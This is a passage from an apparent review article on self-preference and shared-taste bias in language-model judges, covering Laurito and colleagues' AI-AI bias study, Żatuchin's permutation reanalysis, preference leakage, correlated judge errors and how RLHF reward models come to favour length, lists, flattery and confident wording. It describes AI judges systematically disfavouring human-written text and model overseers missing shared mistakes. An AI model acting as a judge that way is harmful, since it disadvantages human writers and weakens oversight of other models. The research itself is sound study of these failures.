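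The items were 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, the writing model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For each paper, it received the full text without the abstract. It also received a target length, because without one the models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones. For each film, it received only the title and year, so it had to recall the plot.

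The judges were prompted to choose which product to recommend to a client, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to recommend for purchase, not which text was better. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, did the same task with texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Laurito and colleagues count a model as biased only to the extent that it chose the model-written option more often than these people did.

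| Item | Writer | People chose model text | Models chose model text | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People and models disagreed about which product description was more persuasive. For papers and films, people also tended to choose GPT-4's version, and in most cases the models chose it even more often.

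Some judges are sensitive to the order of the texts, which may hide part of their preference for model-written text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first option 80% of the time and otherwise picks the model's text 90% of the time. Since each text comes first in half the trials, the judge picks the model's text in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of them, which looks like a weak preference.

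*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, contains two further results on products. When the researchers stopped asking for descriptions that would attract buyers, GPT-4 still chose its own 87% of the time, compared with 88% before. Qwen1.5-4B chose model text only 52% to 56% of the time, while two larger models in the same family chose GPT-4's descriptions 82% to 86% of the time. The small model may not share the preference, or it may be too poor a judge to show it.

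### Is the model text simply better?

Yu (2025), in the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggested that part of the preference could reflect a real difference in quality, since human descriptions, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Yu also suggested that the judges may have responded to a style rather than to the author's identity, because the texts carried no labels.

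In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to describe products and that academics put a lot of effort into their abstracts. They had included the human comparison to account for the possibility that the models' text was better written. They accepted that the judges might be responding to style, but argued that this would still be a mistake, because the style of a description is poor evidence that the product is good.

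That argument is strong for products and weaker for papers. In the 2024 version of the study, Laurito and colleagues noted that an abstract also shows how its authors write, so its style may be informative about the paper. They called the result for papers inconclusive because people had also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts. In the final version, they count it as evidence of bias because the models' preference was stronger than people's.

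The size of that gap depends on whether undecided answers are included. In the 2024 figures, people chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The researchers' figure of 60% includes the undecided answers in the total. Leaving them out, as the researchers did with models' invalid answers, gives 65%. The same change raises the figure for GPT-4's product descriptions only from 28% to 30%, so the gap for products stays large.

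The human comparison is also small, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. They recruited the assistants through an online job board, and a specialist choosing papers for a literature review might judge the abstracts differently.

Even a real bias against human text could come from social bias. Human writing sometimes contains signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and models may rate it lower because of them. Laurito and colleagues think this probably explains part of the preference, and that other differences between human and model prose explain the rest. They haven't yet tested how much each contributes.

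Researchers have found a similar preference in models that screen résumés. An early abstract of Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a self-preference bias of 68% to 88% against human-written résumés, even after controlling for content quality. But a model that prefers its own résumé to a person's might prefer any model's résumé to a person's. To tell whether a model favors its own text or model-written text in general, researchers need to compare how several models judge the same model's text.

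### Do judges like their own model's text most?

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) made this comparison with data from Laurito and colleagues. The same five models wrote and judged the text, so the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five table. Żatuchin rebuilt all three tables from public records of 21,828 valid choices, and every cell matched the published figure.

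He then applied a two-way model like the earlier one to separate the effects of the writer and the judge from the own-model premium. Because every model both wrote and judged, the premium is the average of the five cells in which a model judged its own text, minus the average of the other twenty.

| Item | Own text chosen over human text | Other models' text chosen over human text | Own-model premium (points) | p |
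|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 |

Combining the three tables gives a premium of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to +4.6, p = 0.14). The shared preference was far larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

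The p-values come from an *exact permutation test*. The table shows how often each judge chose a model's text over a human's in an invented example with three models.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's text | 80% | 74% | 71% |
| B's text | 70% | 70% | 64% |
| C's text | 66% | 62% | 63% |

The three cells for a judge's own text average 71.0% and the other six average 67.8%, so the premium is 3.2 points. To test it, a researcher shuffles the judges' names and recalculates the premium. In one shuffle, for example, judge B is treated as the author of A's text and judge A as the author of B's. If judges don't favor their own text, the true names shouldn't tend to give a larger premium than the shuffled ones. Here the true order gives the largest premium of the six possible orders, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. This test can't give a lower p with only three models, so the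 evidence is weak at best.

Five names can be ordered in 120 ways. For products, 29 of these orders gave a premium at least as large as the real one, and for the combined tables, 17 did.

### Why more models help more than more trials

Żatuchin ran a conventional analysis of the individual choices, which supported the opposite conclusion, with a combined premium almost four standard errors above zero. He rejects this result because the variance of the percentages in the cells was about four times what random sampling of choices would produce. For example, in three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

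More trials measure each cell more precisely, but they don't remove the quirks of a particular judge reading a particular writer. Those quirks average out only across many pairs of models. For $k$ models with $n$ trials per cell, the standard error of the premium is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the variation between cells that more trials can't remove, and $p$ is the typical share of choices for model text. Żatuchin uses $\sigma = 0.037$ and $p = 0.7$. With five models and 200 trials per cell, the standard error is 2.5 points. With 1,000 trials per cell it would fall to 2.0, and with unlimited trials only to about 1.9. With ten models and 200 trials per cell, it would fall to 1.6.

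The larger panel also needs fewer trials. Ten models with 200 trials per cell need 20,000 in total and would detect a true premium of five points 92% of the time. Five models with 1,000 trials per cell need 25,000 and would detect it 81% of the time.

With the three tables combined, the design had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so effects below about four points could easily have gone unnoticed. Many of the own-model premiums that remain after careful controls are not much larger than that. The result for films is particularly uncertain because that table alone had only a 42% chance of detecting a premium of five points.

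Order effects could also have hidden a premium for a model's own text. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. This lowered the share of its own descriptions that it chose from 83% to 63%, but Mixtral showed the opposite pattern. The records are detailed enough to remove the choices decided by position for four combinations of writer and item: Llama and Mixtral on products, and GPT-4 on papers and films. Removing them left the average difference between own and other text across the four almost unchanged.

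The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight newer judges favoured their own answers. Those judges compared only model-written answers, whereas Żatuchin's data always pair a model-written text with a human-written one. When one of the two texts is human, the difference between human and model writing may outweigh the smaller differences between models.

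Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and if those systems share a taste, one text could appeal to all of them. The data are public, so anyone can check his calculations. He also cites a study of newer systems with a similar result. By his account, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their preferences about web content.

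### Premiums within families

A taste shared by all models would not produce a family premium, because unrelated models would like the text as much as related models do. The data from Laurito and colleagues include only one related pair, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Żatuchin estimates that these two favoured each other's text 2.2 points less than expected (p = 0.72), but the estimate uses only two cells in each table and can't rule out a family premium of ordinary size.

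Awuni and colleagues provide stronger evidence, since all four of their model families showed a premium and no judge scored its own text. The premium averaged 6.7 points. It was 6.6 when they repeated the judging with smaller models at full numerical precision, so it doesn't seem to come from the compression of the models they first used. Its size depended on the choice of judges, falling to 3.7 points when they left out the Qwen judge.

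These figures may understate the preference, because the order of the answers often affected the judges' verdicts. In 55.4% of pairs, the verdict changed when the order did. Random variation alone can't explain this, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time gives two different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Awuni and colleagues counted changed verdicts as ties, which stops position from creating a false premium but also removes any real preference in those pairs. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the premium was 21.1 points, though these pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's judgements are overrepresented.

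A premium of this size can change a ranking. On one version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of models, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were smaller than 6.7 points. When Awuni and colleagues compared a panel that included a model related to one candidate with a balanced panel, 18.5% of the outcomes differed.

Other researchers have found family premiums using human ratings as the standard. In *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had nine judges score medical answers by five models and compared the scores with physicians' ratings. According to Żatuchin, the premium between sibling models was 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 points in Google's Gemma family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also report family bias, though their human raters, too, may have missed real differences in quality.

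Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four developers. Judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, while the advantage for a model's own answer was 1.22 positions. Half of the judgements in the family average come from models judging their own answers, so the researchers can't separate family preference from self-preference without more models per family and several answers from each model.

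The two averages still offer a clue. Let $o$ be how much higher a judge places its own answer than judges from other families do, and $s$ how much higher it places its sibling's. The own-model premium compares a judge with seven others, one of which is its sibling. If all judges count equally, then

$$o - \frac{s}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{o+s}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives about 1.4 positions for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. If siblings didn't favor each other's answers, the family average would have been only about 0.6. Most of what looks like self-preference in these models may therefore be a preference for the family's way of answering. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the models' names, the own-model premium fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. It therefore didn't depend on telling judges which answer was theirs, which would also fit a preference for the family's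 way of answering.

### Preference leakage

Models can also inherit habits from another developer's model. Developers often train a weaker model on examples written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or its sibling later judges the weaker one, the answers will share the judge's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this *preference leakage* in a paper of the same name. According to Żatuchin's summary, they found that judges favour related models, and they distinguish between models that inherit from the judge and models in its family.

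Suppose a teacher model begins every answer with a definition and ends it with a caveat. A student model trained on those answers learns to do the same. If the teacher then judges the student against a rival and favors this format, the student's score will rise after training even if its answers are no more useful. Its developers may think the training data improved it.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* reports an experiment in which twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and scored all the captions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between writers and between judges, LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, favoured the captions of two of its successors, by 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations. One successor reused LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts. The other learned partly from image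 descriptions written by a model in the same line. The researchers think this shared material probably caused the preference, but they didn't test this by retraining a model without it.

They also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly preferred each other's output. Shared training text or similar designs could explain this, but outsiders can't tell which because the companies don't publish enough about how they trained the models.

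Hidden relationships like these can make a family premium look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge gives its sibling's text six extra points, and a researcher compares it with three judges from other companies. If one of the three was trained on the same family's outputs and also gives six extra points, the three judges' average rises by two. The measured premium then falls to four, although the first judge's preference hasn't changed. If all three had been trained on those outputs and gave six extra points, the measured premium would be zero.

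### Changing the style and the training data

If models favour text because they share its style, giving two texts the same style should weaken the preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with their bias score, which compares a judge's choices with those of the gold judges. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style, and removed it from the panel of gold judges so that it wouldn't assess its own rewriting. The table shows the examples they report in detail.

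| Judge | New style | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that style contributes to self-preference and that the content of the answers may account for some of the rest. But part of the reduction could have occurred because rewriting improved the weaker model's answers. Suppose the weaker model guesses when it judges, so it chooses its own answer half the time. If the gold judges prefer that answer in only 30% of pairs, the model's bias score is 20 points. If rewriting repairs its clumsy answers and the gold judges now prefer them in 43% of pairs, the score falls to 7, even though the model is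 still guessing. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept roughly the same meaning, but this doesn't show that their quality stayed the same.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also trained two models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the same collection of instructional conversations, UltraChat-200k. Llama's bias score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The paper labels the starting figures as those of the developers' own post-trained versions, but it later gives 6.1 and 7.6 for those versions, so the starting figures probably belong to the pretrained models.

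In both comparisons, the models trained on the same data favoured themselves less. The shared-taste account predicts this, because two models that have learned the same style have less reason to prefer their own text to each other's. Both might still prefer that style to a person's, so favouring themselves less doesn't make either a fairer judge of human writing. The training could also have lowered the bias score by making them better judges.

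Chen, Wang and colleagues then looked for signs of self-preference in the models' *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text contributes to a model's processing of the rest. They compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and each version gave its own answers more attention than the other version did. They suggest that this contributes to self-preference. But a judge might also attend closely to an answer it rates poorly, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the attention changed the verdict.

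### Shared style and shared beliefs

Models can share factual beliefs as well as preferences about writing style. A judge model may approve of another model's text because it contains a mistake the judge would also make, regardless of how the text is worded.

In an invented example, three models each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. A1 and A2 are from the same family and give the same wrong answer to 15 questions. A1 and the unrelated B1 give the same wrong answer to only 5. A1 then judges the other models' answers, marking as correct any that match its own. It wrongly approves 15 of A2's answers and 5 of B1's. This ten-point gap looks like a preference for A1's own family's writing, but style played no part in the judgments.

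Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They gave a model a question and two passages that might help answer it, one found by a search system and one written by a model. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each served as both reader and writer. The researchers measured how much each reader relied on the model-written passage and report that models prefer passages they wrote themselves.

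Żatuchin applied his permutation test to these results and found an own-model premium of 14.8 points. The four model names can be ordered in only 24 ways, and the true order gave the largest premium (p = 0.042). The average bias towards model-written passages was 0.595 for a reader's own passages, 0.555 for a sibling's and 0.393 for the other family's. The bias was therefore nearly as large for a sibling's passages as for the reader's own, but with only two families, the evidence for a separate family effect is weak (p = 0.17).

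This premium is much larger than the one in the data from Laurito and colleagues, and Żatuchin offers a reason. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, it includes its own beliefs, so a reader that favours the passage may like its style or simply agree with it. In the data from Laurito and colleagues, the product descriptions by people and models drew on the same facts.

The film summaries fit this explanation better than Żatuchin's account suggests. He treats all three kinds of item as descriptions based on the same facts, but the models wrote about films from memory, given only a title and a year. Films were also the only kind of item with an own-model premium above two points. A judge may have preferred its own summaries because they matched what it remembered of the plot. The film result is too uncertain to settle this, but researchers could test it by giving every writer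 the same plot outline.

Beliefs and style may both affect which text a model prefers. In the stricter test by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers shrank, but did not disappear, when the other model had reached the same wrong answer. The remaining preference could come from the style or from the reasoning behind the answer.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether similar style directly affects which answers judges support. They used a program that represents each text as a list of numbers and calculated how close the texts were. This similarity did not predict which answers the judges supported (p = 0.91). However, the program captures general meaning and style together, and could miss habits such as hedging or frequent use of lists.

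Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) extend the idea beyond families in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. According to Awuni and colleagues' summary, they found that judges prefer functionally similar models, meaning ones that behave like the judge, whoever made them. These models may also make the same mistakes as the judge, which the judge would have trouble noticing.

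Shared errors also limit what developers gain from adding more judges. If $n$ equally reliable judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined score is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent ones. A panel drawn from several companies can cancel a preference that only one model family has, but not a mistake or a taste that all its members share. Their agreement may make the shared error look like a reliable verdict.

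## Does preference training teach judges to reward surface features?

Models could favour similar writing because they were all trained on people's choices between answers. If raters slightly prefer long, tidy or confident answers, this training may teach a model both to write such answers and to score them highly. On this *preference-training account*, a judge favours its own text because the same training shaped how it writes and how it scores.

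Researchers have shown that reward models learn from preference data to favor surface features. They have much weaker evidence that this bias carries over to a general chat model prompted to act as a judge.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit it to raters' choices between pairs of answers, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

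$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. An answer with a reward of 2 should beat one with a reward of 1 in 73% of comparisons.

The formula doesn't account for why a rater chose an answer. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best fit gives the longer answer an extra reward of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, as if it were better.

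The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability of an answer before this training and $p(y)$ the probability afterwards, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] - b\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right]$$

Both averages run over the trained model's answers, and $b$ sets the size of the penalty. At the best trade-off, $r(y) - b\ln[p(y)/p_0(y)]$ has the same value for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving some probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

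$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

When $b$ is small, a mild preference among raters becomes a strong one in the model. With $b = 0.1$, the extra reward of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. Raters who split 60 to 40 could therefore produce a model that almost always writes the longer answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this kind of effect "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty to prevent it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

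### Typicality bias

In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters also have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar and conventional text. They base this on the psychology of repeated exposure and processing fluency. As a measure of how typical a text is, they use its log-probability under a base model, and they write the learned reward as true quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus:

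$$r(y) = q(y) + a \ln p_0(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the trained model gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{q(y)/b}\,e^{(a/b)\ln p_0(y)} = p_0(y)^{\,1+a/b}\,e^{q(y)/b}$$

Training thus raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1 + a/b$. If $a = b$, the power is 2, so two equally good answers that started at odds of 2:1 end at 4:1. If $a = 3b$, they end at 16:1. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the raters themselves have the bias.

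Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, to test whether $a$ is above zero. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more helpful answer was also more probable. They estimated $a$ at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 using the base version of GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one equally far below average.

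Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clear, complete answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one with the same facts. The analysis also didn't adjust for length. Later words in a long answer are usually easier to predict because they have more context, so a preference for long answers could look like a preference for typical ones.

The estimates also don't fit directly into the derivation, because Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.0057 on the total. With $b = 0.1$, the power is then 1.057, which moves odds of 2:1 to about 2.1:1. Long answers often start at far more uneven odds, so the bias could still matter. The 4:1 example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't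 estimate the size of its effect. Developers also usually start preference training from an instruction-tuned model, which may already assign different probabilities to text than the base model does.

Post-trained models often write more uniformly, as typicality bias predicts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) noted that this training narrows a model's outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

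Other parts of training can have this effect too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found a loss of variety during DPO but not during instruction tuning. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, so that model may just have copied its examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the training stage where variety drops most differs between model lineages, and some models' writing is more varied than the text it should match.

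### What reward models favour

Early studies of reward models focused on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, which found that the preferred answers in preference data tend to be longer. Researchers have since examined many other features under tighter controls.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced five features from the training data to the judges' verdicts: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A model rewrote answers to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. Four reward models and three prompted judges chose between the two versions, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

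The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On average, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

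Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on data with added pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the five features. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement fell most for jargon and vagueness, and by only 3.4 points for length. The experiment shows that preference data can change these preferences in an existing reward model, but not that the original data created all of them.

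Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model gave the padded solutions higher scores. Several newer ones scored them so low that wrong answers sometimes scored higher, apparently because the models' developers had overcorrected for length.

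All five reward models still penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A bias like this could partly explain why model reviewers gave lower scores to hesitantly worded papers.

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that penalising length during training may push a model towards flattery or confident wording instead. It also cites a case in which answers grew longer without any reward learned from preferences. The model was rewarded using a checklist, with 90.2% of the weight on things an answer should contain. A long answer has more chances to include them, so wordiness doesn't have to come from raters' preferences.

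### Why this account resembles the familiarity account

Taking logarithms of the formula for the trained model shows how closely reward and predictability are connected:

$$\ln p(y) = \ln p_0(y) + \frac{r(y)}{b} - \text{constant}$$

An answer is predictable to the trained model if the base model gave it high probability, if it earns a high reward, or both. The model mostly writes high-probability answers, so its own text tends to be both predictable to it and high in learned reward. A judge will usually pick the same text whether it responds to predictability or to rewarded features. The link that Wataoka and colleagues found between perplexity and verdicts therefore fits both explanations.

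The same equation suggests a way to separate them. Rearranged, it gives

$$r(y) = b \ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

A researcher with access to a judge from before and after preference training could calculate a text's log-probability under each version. The difference estimates what preference training taught the judge to reward, though only roughly, because real training stops short of the ideal solution. If the judge's verdicts follow this difference and not the earlier version's log-probability, the preference-training account is more likely. If they follow the judge's overall log-probability, regardless of which stage of training made the text predictable, familiarity is more likely.

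One simpler test is to compare judges before and after post-training. Another is to compare judges that started from the same model but were trained on different preference data. If the familiarity account is right, a base model should already favour predictable text. If the preference-training account is right, the preference for rewarded features should appear or grow during preference training, and change with the data.

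### Judges before and after post-training

Nik Khah and Bahreini compared judges at different training stages and found that post-training didn't clearly change which stories the judges preferred. This gives little support to the idea that preference training teaches judges to reward surface features.

Comparing a model's judgments before and after post-training is difficult because base models judge poorly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned judges of the same size and found that the base models couldn't apply a set of written criteria. The difference in verdicts therefore reflected the basic ability to judge as well as any change in taste, so the paper doesn't interpret it as an effect of post-training on taste.

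Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking which answer in a pair a base model gave the higher probability, instead of asking it for a verdict. They used 2,500 pairs from each of four preference collections. Across five base models, the more probable answer was the preferred one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Base models thus lean towards preferred text before any preference training, although better answers may simply be more probable. One of the four collections recorded GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

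Experiments on other biases give conflicting answers. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reports that post-trained models mostly showed stronger cognitive biases than their base versions, such as overvaluing guaranteed outcomes. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that Llama 2's chat models were less sensitive than its base models to leading wording in survey questions. These tests involved choices and opinions, so they are weak evidence about how models judge writing.

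### The base model or the preference data?

Reward models allow a cleaner comparison because developers can build a working judge from either a base or a post-trained model. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on pairs of answers that people had already compared. Another model rewrote each pair, removing a surface feature from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong after the rewrite.

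| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, base | 31.8% | 38.4% | 20.6% |
| Reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 38.2% | 35.2% | 20.7% |
| Reward model from Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 30.8% | 40.4% | 18.6% |
| Skywork V2 reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
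| o4-mini, prompted | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Prometheus 7B V2, a chat model trained to judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% |

The first three reward models come from one series and gave similar results, even though one started from a base model and the others from models with different amounts of post-training. Earlier post-training therefore seems to matter less than the reward model's own training. The Skywork model was about as accurate as the second model on the original pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but much less sensitive to the added features. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute this to its larger and better-filtered preference data.

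A reward model's preferences also depend on its base model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank text from their own base model, or from its lineage, slightly higher than other reward models do. This remained true when the researchers separated the reward models by their training data, so shared preference data can't fully explain it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives an example involving values rather than style. It compared the probabilities that models gave to one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, and found that Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love".

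However, learned reward differs from predictability under the base model. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Google's base Gemma models ranked "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" among their most probable words, but none of these ranked near the top in the instruction-tuned Gemma models or the reward models.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more predictable each answer was to one language model than to nine others, which removes the predictability that all the models share. The average absolute correlation between this measure and reward was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so a reward model may reward one model's style and penalise another's. The researchers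 suggest that reward models learn these preferences from the model-written answers in their training data.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also suspect that part of self-preference comes from pretraining, because two models still favoured their own text after training on the same conversations. But the models were trained to imitate those conversations, and the experiment used no preference data.

### Do these tastes pass to a prompted judge?

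A reward model's preferences can affect an ordinary chat model's verdicts only if the chat model learns to write in the rewarded way and then applies the same standard when judging. It could do the first without the second, for example by learning to put lists in its answers without learning to print "A" whenever answer A contains a list. In theory the trained model contains the learned reward, as the difference between two log-probabilities, but a prompted judge isn't asked to calculate it. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether the biases they found pass from reward models to the language models that learn from them.

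Prompted judges favour some of the same features. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models' choices on flattery were much closer to people's. The prompted judges therefore didn't simply reproduce these reward models' preferences, though the judges' developers had probably used other reward models and data.

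In Zhou, Huang and colleagues' test, general chat models were mostly more robust than models trained specifically to judge. Even the low figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are partly due to inconsistency. Across all the biases tested, the rewriting turned 384 of its correct verdicts into wrong ones but also 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Prompted judges may also benefit from instructions to ignore length, like the one in Zheng and colleagues' prompt, whereas a standard reward model gets no such instruction.

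Judges from different developers also have different biases, as the preference-training account would predict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style biases between 0.10 and 0.76 in prompted judges, and a preference for long answers that varies by model family. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds a length bias in three of four judges, all but Skywork, and suggests that differences in training may be responsible.

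Em dash use varies in a similar way. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, and the post-trained version used none. An OpenAI model used 14.03. The study attributes the difference to each developer's post-training, although it couldn't examine OpenAI's base model.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* found nine judges that disfavoured their own text, which we would not expect if preference training always taught a model to write what it rewards. One possible reason is that a judge may reward a feature, such as detail, that other models' answers have more of.

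A direct test would train two copies of one chat model against reward models that differ only in how much they reward, for example, lists. Researchers would then prompt both copies to judge the same answers. If the copy trained to write lists also scored other models' lists higher than the other copy did, preference training would have taught it to reward lists as a judge.

### Surface features can indicate quality

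A preference for a surface feature is sometimes justified. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover more of the question. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people also usually preferred the versions with lists, and the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of those pairs. After the extra training, disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the reward models had moved away from a preference that people shared.

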